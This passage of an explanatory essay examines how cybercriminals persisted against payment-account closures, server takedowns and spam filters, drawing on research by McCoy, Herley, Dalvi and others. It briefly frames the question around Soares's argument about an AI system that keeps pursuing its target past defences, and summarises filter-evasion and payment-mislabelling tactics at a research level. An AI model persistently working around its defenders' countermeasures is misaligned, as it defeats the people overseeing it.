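- Average monthly profit: $1.3 million ÷ 7 ≈ $186,000

The programme would therefore have lost more than three months' profit, plus any sales it missed while looking for a new processor. RX-Promotion did temporarily lose the ability to take payments for controlled drugs, and this and the accompanying fines caused it to make a loss in at least one month.

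The advertisers' earnings were very unequal. At GlavMed, one of the other two programmes, the median advertiser earned $292 a year. The five highest earners across the three programmes each made more than $1 million in twelve months. McCoy and colleagues suggest that stopping a few of these people would do a programme disproportionate damage.

### Closing the bank accounts

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tested whether attacking payments worked in practice. In 2011 Visa had tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines. A company that found counterfeits of its products for sale could buy one and complain to the card network. The network then identified the seller's bank and told it to act or risk a fine.

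The researchers followed 25 drug programmes and 15 software programmes over two years, making 429 successful purchases in 676 attempts. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. Nearly all accounts disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. A seller could replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars, but losing a bank could mean weeks of work and hundreds of thousands of dollars withheld.

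The table shows what happened the next time the researchers tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use.

| Result of the next purchases | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
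| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. They did not make purchases from drug sellers more likely to stop altogether. Among software sellers, the share of accounts where purchases stopped altogether doubled to 38%, but that was only six accounts. A refused order also doesn't prove that a seller had lost its bank, because some sellers had learned to recognise test buyers.

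One drug programme, PharmCash, kept going by opening new bank accounts. In November 2011, complaints reached the two banks where it had an account, one in Mauritius and one in Georgia. It opened another account at each bank, lost those after further complaints, and then opened two more in China.

Software sellers found this harder, because one large software maker complained about every programme and then about each new account the programme opened. Any bank that took on such a client could expect trouble almost immediately. In late November 2011, a programme called OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, someone on a Russian-language forum wrote that all such programmes had closed.

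This was a slight exaggeration. Two programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about fakes of it. Another took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. The complaints were also not the only cause of the disruption, because a Latvian bank that several software sellers used got into difficulties at about the same time for unrelated reasons.

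Drug sellers faced fewer and less systematic complaints, and their trade was larger and more profitable. They still suffered, and one advertiser wrote in March 2012 that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Some programmes closed, and the survivors tried several countermeasures:

- **Screening customers.** Some sellers telephoned new buyers or asked for a scan of their driving licence, and one began asking for a prescription. This made test purchases harder but also drove away real customers. One advertiser said that only about 10% of his orders were now going through.
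- **Dropping brand names.** Sellers offered sildenafil instead of Viagra, so that the owner of the brand would have less to complain about. Many customers might not recognise the name.
- **Mislabelling sales.** Each card payment carries a code for the type of business. About 90% of drug sales had the correct code in 2010, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% had a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. This made the accounts less secure, because many banks close a mislabelled account as soon as they learn of it, even if no brand owner has complained.
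- **Avoiding cards.** Some drug sellers turned to Western Union, bank transfers or cash on delivery. Software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, by all accounts without success.

The screening had the same drawback as a strict spam filter, except that now the criminals were losing legitimate business to false alarms.

It isn't clear how much the complaints reduced spam. Spam's share of email fell to a five-year low in 2012, while the complaints continued, but McCoy and colleagues measured payments, not the number of messages. A spammer who could no longer earn commissions on software could also advertise something else.

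### Takedowns measured before and after

Takedowns of servers and websites have had shorter-lived effects. Researchers counted different things when studying them, so the sizes of the declines are only roughly comparable.

| Takedown | Fall | Recovery | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, a hosting company, November 2008 | About 60% of attempted spam | About 4 months | Other botnets |
| 15 sites selling denial-of-service attacks, December 2018 | Significant but temporary | A few weeks | Other sites and new web addresses |
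| 48 such services, December 2022 | 20–40% of attacks worldwide | At most about 6 weeks | Other services and new web addresses |
| 11 such services, May 2023 | Minimal | Sites back in a median of 42 hours | New web addresses |
| Lumma Stealer, May 2025 | Slight dip in accounts targeted | 1–2 months | New web addresses and Russian hosting |

McColo was a Californian company whose customers included the operators of six large botnets. Complaints to McColo had achieved nothing, but its two internet providers disconnected it after the Washington Post showed them evidence of what its customers were doing. The hijacked computers stayed infected but stopped sending spam, because they no longer received instructions. Spamhaus, which publishes blacklists of spam senders, noticed that the computers started sending spam again when McColo briefly got back online through another provider.

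Spamhaus recorded the 60% fall in the table, but other reports put the fall anywhere from 5% to 90%. Much of the difference probably comes from where people measured. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined the mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam caught by blacklists fell by a larger percentage than spam as a whole. On some days before the shutdown, the provider rejected as many as 900,000 messages because they were addressed to people who didn't exist; afterwards, it rejected only about 50,000 a day.

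The silenced botnets had therefore been sending a lot of spam that was easy to block. Cloudmark, a firm that filters mail for large providers, told The Register (2008) that it had seen little change in spam volume, because the shutdown had hit "mediocre" spammers and missed the most successful ones. People with good filters probably noticed much less improvement than the headline figures suggested.

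Spam was back at its old level by the second half of March 2009, according to Google figures reported by eWeek. Google measured average growth of 1.2% a day in the first quarter, enough to almost triple spam in 90 days and reverse a fall of nearly two-thirds. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also reports a full recovery, even though 87% of the regions that sent spam had shown some reduction. Google's Amanda Kleha suggested that spammers were building sturdier botnets that each sent less, or were holding back some capacity to avoid exposing a new hosting company.

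### Booters and their customers

Denial-of-service attacks flood a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks from a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. In 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter sites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), which used data from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, found that the seizure reduced attack traffic only temporarily. One seized service had already registered a spare web address, which was among the world's million most popular sites within three days, according to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020). The seizure also left in place the badly configured servers that booters use to amplify their attacks.

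Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, taking offline about half of the booters then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found that 25 of the 48 services came back, in a median of 19 hours. When police seized 11 services the following May, nine of them for the second time, all 11 returned. The median time operators took to get a new site working after registering its address fell from 8 hours after the first wave to 2 hours after the second. Operators had also begun to avoid American registration companies, which had handled 88% of the addresses seized in the first wave but 69% in the second.

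The revived sites attracted 80 to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones, yet the number of attacks worldwide recovered within about six weeks. Customers had probably moved to booters that the police hadn't seized. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other, so many customers already knew of alternatives. This is displacement, as when chip cards pushed some fraud online, but here the customers moved as well as the criminals.

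The operation did some lasting damage. Twenty-three services from the first wave never returned, and forum and chat discussions suggest that customers felt less safe. Britain's National Crime Agency had encouraged that fear by setting up fake booters that warned people who registered. Some of the researchers helped with the operation, so they weren't wholly independent, but their main finding is that its effect on attacks was brief. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) describes the aim as "ensuring the market never feels stable again" rather than shutting it down permanently.

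Warning customers can be much cheaper than seizing sites. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts telling British users that these attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries continued to rise, but the difference disappeared soon after the adverts ended. In April 2026, European police emailed 75,000 customers to ask them to stop, according to a headline listed by the security vendor Aviatrix.

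### Lumma's return

Lumma Stealer is malware that steals passwords and files, and its developers rent it to other criminals. In May 2025, police and technology companies seized or blocked about 2,300 of its web addresses, including the pages where customers logged in. Its main developer said that the police had also wiped his server and its backups twice. They couldn't take the server because it was in a country beyond their reach, and he claimed to have restored access to it.

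Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped only slightly that month and returned to usual levels during June and July. Anvilogic's *Lumma Stealer Returns with Active Campaigns Despite Disruption*, citing Trend Micro's data, reports that the number of web addresses controlling the malware rose from one in late May to more than 450 by mid-June. The operators hid more than 200 of their sites behind Cloudflare, an American company, in April and May, but fewer than 20 in June and July. The number hosted by Selectel, a Russian company, rose from 20 in May to 239 in June.

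Later in 2025, somebody published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Lumma's activity then fell markedly, and many customers switched to two rival products, Vidar and StealC. Trend Micro detected more Lumma activity again from the week of 20 October. Exposing a few people seems to have hurt Lumma more than losing 2,300 web addresses did, although victims may have gained little because customers moved to rivals. Trend Micro sells security software and sees only attacks on its own customers, so neither fall measures Lumma's activity worldwide.

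### Which losses were slow to replace?

Web addresses took hours to replace, and servers took a few weeks. Spammers needed about four months to recover from the shutdown of McColo, a hosting company, because they had lost control of whole botnets at once. But other companies were willing to host them, and they could avoid depending so heavily on one host again.

Bank accounts were the slowest to replace because the banks had their own reasons to refuse. Visa could fine a bank in Latvia or Mauritius even if the police there would not act, whereas Lumma's operators could move to a host that seemed less likely to cooperate with the police. Drug sellers still often found another bank. In the software campaign, however, somebody kept checking for new accounts and complained about each one, so a new bank helped a seller only briefly. The same persistence would achieve less against web addresses,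 since a seller can register another before the defender has finished reporting the last.

Customers' trust can also be slow to rebuild. The revived booters had working sites within days but regained only a small part of their audience. Losing customers hurt those businesses much more than it reduced attacks, because customers who no longer trusted one seller could find another. To reduce attacks further, defenders would have to make customers distrust the whole market, which was the purpose of the fake booters.

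Closing card accounts works only against criminals who need card payments. Booters' revenue fell significantly when PayPal shut down their accounts in 2017, but they switched to cryptocurrency and stayed in business. Counterfeit software sellers failed with Bitcoin, probably because shoppers asked to pay in an unfamiliar way can easily buy elsewhere. A company that has lost its files to ransomware has no such choice, so the gang can demand cryptocurrency without needing a merchant account.

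## Does needing only one success give attackers the advantage?

Needing only one success is an advantage to an attacker who wants one particular target and will spend almost anything to reach it. It matters much less when criminals attack millions of ordinary people for money, because they need enough successes to cover the cost of their failed attempts.

The usual argument is that a defender must close every gap, while an attacker has to find only one. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, quotes several versions of it in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* before rejecting it for most internet users. In one of them, the computer scientist Fred Schneider writes that "a secure system must defend against all possible attacks", including attacks the defender doesn't know about. Persistence seems to make the defender's position worse. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts and someone tries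 300 times:

- Chance that every attempt fails: 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%
- Chance that at least one succeeds: 100% − 5% = 95%

A defence that stopped 99.9% of attempts would hold out longer, but after 3,000 attempts the attacker would again have a 95% chance of having got in.

This calculation assumes that the attacker loses nothing by failing and that the defender learns nothing from the failures. Herley mainly disputes the first assumption. When he wrote, about two billion people used the internet. Even two million criminals would each have had 1,000 users to attack, so most people could not have had a persistent attacker of their own. Most users also ignored most security advice and escaped regular harm. If one gap were as bad as having no defence, criminals would have robbed nearly all of them.

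### Paying for the failures

Someone who attacks for money will carry on only if the average gain from an attack exceeds its cost. The average has to include failed attacks, and the cost has to include finding victims and turning access into money. In the example above, one attempt in 100 succeeds. If each attempt takes $10 worth of work, the attacker spends an average of $1,000 per success. If a success brings in only $500, he will go out of business however many gaps remain.

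Criminals can avoid much of this cost with a scalable attack, whose total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Phishing emails and worms are scalable because reaching another million people takes little extra work. But the cost is never quite zero. If it were, Herley argues, spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

Scalable attacks are also easy to notice. A criminal who emails millions of people alerts the mail services, which can then block the rest of his messages. He also alerts other criminals, who may copy his method and compete for the same victims.

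Most known attacks aren't scalable, because they need some work on each victim. Herley and Dinei Florêncio give an example in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Some people use their dog's name as a password, so a criminal who learns the name may occasionally get into a bank account. But if each name cost $1 to find out, and one in 10,000 opened an account from which he could steal $2,000, he would lose money by trying this on a large number of people, because he would spend about $10,000 for every $2,000 he stole.

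Defenders can therefore protect people by making each victim take a little more money or effort to attack, even if the attack still works. Herley mentions the old proposal to charge for every email. At a tenth of a cent each, a million messages would cost $1,000, and with the 15 responses per million that Graham estimated, the spammer would pay about $67 per response. A spammer with a botnet, however, might leave the owners of the hijacked computers to pay. Another security feature loads programs into unpredictable places in each computer's memory, so an attacker who knows where to find a flaw on one machine has to find it again on the next.

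### Finding profitable victims

An attacker who has to work on each victim needs to choose well. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and that the attacker makes money only if at least one attack in 20 succeeds. If he chose people at random, one attack in 10,000 would succeed. He needs some visible sign, such as a job or an address, that improves his chances enough:

- 1/20 ÷ 1/10,000 = 10,000 ÷ 20 = 500

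The sign must be about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. In a city of a million people, 100 would be profitable targets. If half of those 100 had the sign, no more than about 950 of the other 999,900 people could have it.

Few signs are that good. Herley compares the problem with medical tests, which doctors have improved over decades by learning from millions of known cases. Mammograms flag about 94% of women with breast cancer and about 6.5% of women without it, so a positive result is only 14.5 times as likely for a woman with the disease. A criminal whose sign was as good as a mammogram would find 94 of the city's 100 profitable targets but also flag about 65,000 other people, so only about one attack in 690 would succeed.

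The same sign becomes less useful as profitable targets become rarer. If a sign gives a 90% chance of success when one person in 100 is profitable, it gives only about a 0.9% chance when one in 100,000 is. (Herley puts the second figure at 0.09%, but he uses an approximation that doesn't hold for chances as high as 90%.)

This may explain why some scammers tell such implausible stories. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, notes that sending the first email costs almost nothing, while each reply leads to a lot of correspondence. A plausible email would attract many people who became suspicious before paying. An absurd one puts most of them off at the start, so the scammer spends his time on the most gullible.

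Herley also calculates that when profitable targets become scarcer, the number of victims can fall even faster. In his example, a successful attack gains nine times what an unsuccessful one costs, and one person in ten is a profitable target. The attacker earns most by attacking about 82% of the profitable targets, or 8.2% of the whole population, along with some people who yield nothing. If only one person in 100 is profitable and nothing else changes, he does best by attacking only about 34% of the profitable targets, or 0.34% of the population. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore reduces actual victims about 24-fold, because doubtful prospects are no longer worth attacking. Defenders can make it even harder for him to choose targets by creating fake bank accounts that look worth attacking, or by replying to scam emails to waste the sender's time.

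The argument depends on attacks taking work. If each attack cost a tenth as much and a success still brought in the same amount, the attacker would need only one success in 200 attacks, and the sign he uses to pick targets would need to be only 50 times more common among profitable ones. Herley counted long persuasion among the attacks that don't scale, because a person had to do it. The FBI now reports that criminals use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations at once, which weakens this part of his reply.

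### Turning access into money

A thief who gets into a bank account still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover a fraud, so the thief usually needs a money mule, someone who receives the transfer and sends the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Mules often don't know they are helping a thief. Each is useful only once or twice before the bank starts canceling the payments, so the number of mules limits theft more than the number of stolen passwords does. Herley thinks this is why stolen bank details reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

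Other kinds of access were worth even less. Criminals could sell a thousand hijacked computers in a rich country for about $100 to $180. Most passwords for email and social networks were hard to turn into money. The botnet behind a third of the world's spam earned only a few million dollars. Herley thinks the hackers who wiped the journalist Matt Honan's devices would probably have been disappointed if they had tried to make money from their access, though Honan felt lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank accounts.

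If Herley is right, losing their means of collecting payment should hurt criminals more than losing their means of access. The campaign against counterfeit software supports him, since most sellers closed after repeatedly losing their bank accounts.

Ransomware shows how getting paid can become easier for criminals. Herley mentioned it as one possible way to make money from a hijacked computer, and thought it worked best against people without good backups. Gangs later attacked the backups too, and companies paid them in cryptocurrency, which no bank can reverse. Investment scammers don't need access because they persuade victims to send the money themselves. The difficulty of getting paid therefore restrains criminals only while banks and other payment companies can stop or reverse the payment.

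### One target worth almost any effort

Herley accepts that the one-success argument applies to some targets. If the gain is large enough, or each attempt is cheap enough, the need to make a profit no longer restrains the attacker. Someone who spends $10 on each attempt against a system worth $50 million to him could afford five million failures. A spy who wants secrets doesn't have to turn them into money or search a large population for victims. Herley thinks the traditional rule, that the defender must block every attack, is appropriate for such targets, and he doubts that a defender who makes only a limited effort can beat an unconstrained attacker.

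Few people are worth attacking individually. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that an attacker who works on victims one at a time needs targets whose value to him is both far above average and easy to see. A bank's central payment system meets both conditions, but most of the bank's customers don't.

A determined attacker with one target may never succeed, because the defender may learn from the failed attempts. Suppose each attempt starts with a 1% chance of success, and the defender halves that chance after every 50 attempts. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding then stays below 64%, however long he keeps trying. Suppose instead that the defender improves more slowly, so that the chance falls to a half of its original value after 50 attempts, a third after 100, a quarter after 150 and so on. The attacker will then almost certainly succeed if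 he keeps trying, but he needs about 11,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success, compared with about 300 if the defender never improves.

A persistent attacker's chance of success therefore depends heavily on how fast the defender improves. But a 64% risk is still too high for someone protecting against a single irreversible harm.

### Which side has more to lose?

Biologists have studied a similar contest between predators and prey. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, argue that the side under stronger pressure may evolve faster, and call one form of this the life-dinner principle. In their illustration, adapted from Aesop and quoted in Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle*, a rabbit runs faster than a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox that loses the race misses a meal and may still breed, but a rabbit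 that loses dies. Genes that make foxes lose races can therefore last longer than genes that make rabbits lose them.

On this argument, a single defeat matters because of its effect on the loser. An attacker who needs only one success may still improve more slowly than the defender if he loses little by failing and the defender loses a great deal by being beaten.

The principle doesn't always favour defenders. A cuckoo chick, the attacker in this case, has more to lose than its host. It usually dies if the host recognises it as an impostor, but a host that raises a cuckoo may breed again the following year. Dawkins and Krebs suggest that thinking in terms of arms races may help explain why hosts are good at spotting cuckoo eggs but bad at spotting cuckoo chicks.

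Prey escape surprisingly often. Humphreys and Ruxton, in *The Dicey Dinner Dilemma*, report that one kind of sea star catches less than 2% of the moving prey it targets, and that even lions usually fail more than half the time. But they doubt that the life-dinner principle is the general explanation. They cite Abrams's objection that a predator that fails often enough starves, so repeated failure can eventually harm it as much as failure harms the prey. They also cite Carlsson and colleagues, who argue that the pressure on each side depends on what share of the prey's deaths the predator causes and what share of the predator's diet the prey provides.

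The same objection applies to spam. A spammer loses almost nothing when one message is blocked, and most readers lose only a few seconds when one gets through. But a filter change that blocks all of a spammer's mail may put him out of business, while the mail service would survive one more successful campaign. Which side has more to lose therefore depends on whether a defeat means one message or a month of messages.

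The Conficker worm is a clearer test of the principle, at least for defenders. After the worm's creators abandoned it, the owners of infected computers had little to lose by leaving it there, and many did so for years. We would expect this from a side under weak pressure, but other explanations are possible. For example, some owners may not have known how to remove the worm.

Humphreys and Ruxton propose a different reason why prey escape. During a chase, an animal may take a dangerous route that the predator isn't willing to follow. Suppose a rabbit has a 50% chance of dying if it stays on safe ground. A steep slope would kill it 20% of the time, and a fox that followed would have a 40% chance of catching it:

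- Rabbit's risk if the fox follows: 1 − (0.8 × 0.6) = 52%
- Rabbit's risk if the fox gives up: 20%

If the harm the fox risks on the slope is greater than 52% of the value of a meal, it should give up. The rabbit has then cut its risk from 50% to 20% without running any faster. Criminals who can easily find other victims behave like this fox. But an attacker who wants one particular target may persist, like a fox that follows the rabbit down the slope. In that case, the rabbit would have done slightly better on safe ground.

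Dawkins and Krebs also list four ways in which an arms race can end:

- One side drives the other to extinction.
- One side reaches the best arrangement for itself and prevents the other from doing so.
- Both reach an arrangement that neither can improve by small changes, as flowers and bees may have done.
- The race never settles, and the two sides go through the same changes again and again.

A stalemate in security could take either of the last two forms. Losses might stay within limits because both sides have stopped changing, or because each new method brings only a temporary gain. The history of spam looks more like the second.

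### Answering the other side's last move

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this kind of repetition as a game between a spammer and a filter, in which each chooses the best response to what the other is doing. The filter starts as a naive Bayes classifier trained on undisguised mail. In one version of the game, the spammer gains 20 points for each message delivered and loses one point for each innocent word he adds. He looks for the disguise that gets past the filter with the fewest added words, and doesn't use one if it would take more than 20.

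The odds that the message in the earlier example is spam are 400 to 1, and the filter blocks anything above 9 to 1. If each innocent word divides the odds by 3, the spammer needs four words and gains 20 − 4 = 16 points. If each word divides the odds by only 1.2, he needs 21 words and would lose more points by adding them than the 20 he gets for delivery. He therefore leaves the message as it is and the filter blocks it, even though a disguise exists that would get it through.

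The best defence is for the filter to predict which messages the spammer would disguise and how they would look afterwards. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. They counted blocking a legitimate message as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| Filter and type of spam | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
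|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, spam with added words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that expects added words, spam with added words | 93 | 0 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but the filter designed to counter this trick worked as well as if no words had been added. Replacing suspicious words with synonyms was harder to counter. The ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages, and the filter designed to counter the substitutions still missed 164.

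The filter designed to anticipate added words also produced fewer false positives. Its design assumed that spammers would rarely send an obvious sales pitch undisguised, so an undisguised message that looked a little like spam was probably legitimate. That inference is sound for one round, but a spammer can exploit it in the next. Suppose he has 900 messages to send, either plain or padded with innocent words. Two legitimate messages resemble the plain ones and five resemble the padded ones.

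1. The spammer sends plain messages. The filter sees 900 spam messages for every two legitimate ones of this type, and learns to block them.
2. The spammer pads all 900 messages, and they get through.
3. The filter learns to block padded messages. Since the only plain messages it now sees are legitimate, it starts delivering those again.
4. The spammer removes the padding, and all 900 messages get through again.

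If each side responds only to the other's last move, the cycle can continue forever. The filter's designer could end it by blocking both types, but users would then lose seven legitimate messages, instead of the two or five they lose when only one type is blocked.

Dalvi and colleagues found the same kind of repetition when they let their two players continue for many rounds. Once spammers had used certain innocent words, the filter stopped treating those words as innocent. The spammers dropped the words, the filter began treating them as innocent again, and the spammers went back to using them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, and the players never reached an equilibrium, a state in which neither could gain by changing only its own strategy.

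The model therefore predicts that old tricks will return after defenders stop guarding against them. This fits a finding by Calais Guerra and colleagues that an older kind of spam increased again in 2010, after SpamAssassin had become worse at detecting it. But the real cycle took years and involved many separate spammers, so it doesn't show that they were deliberately responding to the filter's last change.

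Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each player knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows how the filter works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume perfect knowledge of the filter. But they developed efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough about some common filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message, to attack them. They showed that these methods work on real spam data. Keeping a filter secret may therefore only delay an attacker who can test it.

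A more serious limitation of the game is that players can choose only from a fixed list of moves. A spammer can add words to a message, but can't acquire a botnet or switch from selling pills to stealing passwords. The model explains why spammers and filters kept repeating the same moves, but not how some spammers came to do more damage with each message they delivered.

### What if both sides spend more?

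Attackers and defenders may both get more money or better tools. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines which side benefits when both increase their spending. In one of the paper's models, both search a program for zero-days. The defender fixes every flaw he finds, so the attacker can use a flaw only if the defender misses it.

Suppose the program has ten flaws, both sides search at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw. If each side finds five, the defender has fixed half of all the flaws, so on average half of the attacker's five are still usable. The general calculation is the number of flaws the attacker finds, multiplied by the share the defender misses:

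| Flaws found by each side | Calculation | Usable flaws, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 × 7/10 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 × 5/10 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 × 3/10 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 × 1/10 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 × 0/10 | 0 |

At first, more searching by both sides helps the attacker, because an attacker and a defender who have each found only a few flaws will seldom have found the same ones. Once both have found more than half of the flaws, further searching helps the defender, who has fewer left to find.

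The model also shows how much work a single success can require. If the defender has found one flaw, the attacker has to find an average of about 1.1 to have one he can use. If the defender has found five, the attacker has to find two. If the defender has found nine, the attacker has to find all ten, which means searching as thoroughly as a perfect defender would.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. A wall along half of a border does little good, because the enemy can go around it. Extending it along the whole border makes it much more than twice as useful. In general, when both sides spend more, the defender gains if it can eventually cover every point of attack and if full coverage of a point makes attacks there fail. Until the defender spends enough to do that, the attacker can concentrate on the gaps.

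Missile defence may never reach that stage. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. If the enemy fires 10 missiles, one gets through on average, and if both sides fire ten times as many, 10 get through. To prevent this, the defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, partly because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

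A spam filter, like a missile defence system, lets through some share of what is sent. If a mail service receives ten times as much spam, it can buy ten times as many computers to scan it, but ten times as much will still reach users unless the filter misses a smaller share. Spammers are limited too, because they have to pay for the extra messages and still make a profit.

The software model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the single period it covers. Real programs change constantly, so a defender may find flaws quickly and still have as many left as before. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both used the same automated tool and each found the same five flaws, the attacker would have no usable flaws instead of an average of 2.5.

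Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to automated tools for finding flaws, which act much like a larger budget for both sides. Such tools might help attackers at first and defenders later, provided that defenders eventually find most flaws and do so faster than programmers create new ones. If the tools led both sides to the same flaws more often, defenders might benefit sooner. They also mention the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find. The most sophisticated study they knew of, from the research organisation RAND, supported his argument but did not settle the question. If he was right, software was still at the stage where extra searching by both sides helped attackers.

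Google's counts of exploited zero-days, which showed no clear trend from 2023 to 2025, are a rough test of the predicted rise and fall. If both sides were searching harder during those years, the counts provide no evidence that defenders had yet found most of the flaws. In the model, the number of usable flaws changes little near its peak, going from 2.4 to 2.5 and back to 2.4 as each side's discoveries rise from four to six. The steady counts might therefore mean that the balance is about to shift toward defenders, or equally that new software is adding flaws as fast as defenders remove them. Three years of detected cases can't distinguish these explanations.

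The model also treats a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it. But WannaCry's victims hadn't installed a patch that already existed, so spending more on finding flaws wouldn't have helped them.

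## Does persistence require an attacker with goals of its own?

An attack can persist without anyone directing it. The Conficker worm kept running for years after defenders cut it off from its creators, and a market in hacking tools carried on after police arrested its leading supplier. But in nearly every known case where an attack got past new defences, a person thought of the new method.

Soares's argument about AI concerns a single system that keeps pursuing its target, but the attackers in these histories were rarely a single opponent like that. When people say that "the spammers" got around a filter, they may mean a program that kept repeating itself, a gang that changed its plans, or a crowd of unconnected people in which those who failed gave up and newcomers copied those who remained.

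### A program that repeats itself

*Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) compared viruses with a list of properties that researchers associate with living things, and found some striking resemblances. Each virus was suited to a particular kind of computer, much as a species is suited to a habitat. The DenZuk virus searched for copies of the Brain virus and overwrote them. The number of infected systems was roughly doubling every year.

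Spafford nevertheless concluded that viruses were not alive. A virus is only a set of instructions, and the computer does the copying. He compared it to the blueprints for a photocopier. Someone could build the machine and use it to copy the blueprints, but we wouldn't say that the blueprints had reproduced. Viruses also didn't evolve, because programmers, he wrote, were "the only source of change". Even polymorphic viruses changed only their appearance, in ways a person had designed.

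He still expected viruses to cause trouble for many years even if nobody wrote another one, because several hundred were well established on computers and stored disks. Conficker later showed how long an established infection can last. While its creators were active, they designed the worm with defenders in mind. The Honeynet Project, a security research group, found that two versions blocked connections to the networks of antivirus and security companies. Once the creators had gone, the worm could only repeat what they had programmed it to do, but Asghari and colleagues found that it survived on computers that nobody had cleaned.

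### People who plan around setbacks

A person can prepare for a defence before meeting it. Ekblom (2015), in *Terrorism*, calls this ability rare in nature. People can imagine doing something, see how it would go wrong and choose something else, whereas other species mostly have to learn from actual failures.

Criminals routinely plan around the measures used against them. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) surveys a decade of research on criminal markets and gives several examples. Sellers of fake antivirus software adjusted how many complaints they refunded to keep disputed payments within each payment processor's limit. Sellers of counterfeit luxury goods stockpiled web addresses to replace any that brand owners seized. Some criminal forums interviewed new members and reportedly marked their pages to trace leaks.

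However, having goals doesn't guarantee persistence. Ekblom notes that casual criminals who lose an easy opportunity rarely move on to one that is harder, riskier and less rewarding. Terrorist groups may persist for years or even generations, because their members believe in a cause and trust one another. Both can plan, but terrorists may tolerate more difficulty and risk.

### A crowd that seems to learn

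A group can appear to change tactics even when none of its members does. Suppose 1,000 spammers each use one trick and never change it. At first, 900 use trick A and 100 use trick B. A new filter then makes A unprofitable, so each month 90% of A's users give up, compared with 10% of B's. Newcomers replace everyone who leaves, and each copies the trick of a randomly chosen survivor.

| | Spammers using A | Spammers using B |
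|---|---|---|
| Before the new filter | 900 | 100 |
| After one month | 500 | 500 |
| After two months | 100 | 900 |

In the first month, 90 spammers are left using each trick, so the 820 newcomers divide equally between A and B. No spammer switches tricks, but someone who saw only the messages would think that the spammers had studied the filter and switched to B within two months.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made a similar argument about ordinary businesses. Firms that make a profit survive and the others close, whether the profit came from good judgement or luck. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, point out that economists can therefore make useful predictions about firms that don't work out how to maximise their profits. Alchian claimed only that selection would occur without foresight, not that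 foresight was useless.

In *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007), Brian Hayes preferred to think of spam as a disease rather than as one side of an arms race. A handwritten filter rule is like an antibiotic that works against one kind of bacterium. A filter that learns from examples is more like the immune system, which can respond to almost anything but may let you fall ill the first time. When spammers add innocent words to their messages and the filter starts blocking legitimate mail that contains them, this resembles an allergy. Hayes thought that spam might end up as a "low-grade fever" that neither kills email nor goes away.

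Pathogens mutate at random, so Hayes looked for signs that spam did too. A spammer can write "Viagra" in 62,424 ways just by replacing letters with similar-looking characters. If software had chosen a new spelling for each message, most spellings would have turned up only once. Hayes read about 10,000 of his spam messages and found 113 spellings, then searched for them in all 88,324 messages he had received over three years. Only a few appeared just once, while "V1agra" appeared more than 400 times. Spammers often used a spelling for a few months and then stopped using it for a while, and the use of different spellings rose and fell together. Hayes inferred that a few people were sending most of these messages.

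His data came from one person's mail, and he searched the full collection only for spellings he had found in the smaller sample. Still, the data suggest that the disease comparison fits the overall pattern better than it fits the origin of the variants. They are also a reason not to see adaptation everywhere, since the correct spellings were by far the most common, although his filter caught nearly all the messages however they spelled the word.

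### How a criminal market replaces a supplier

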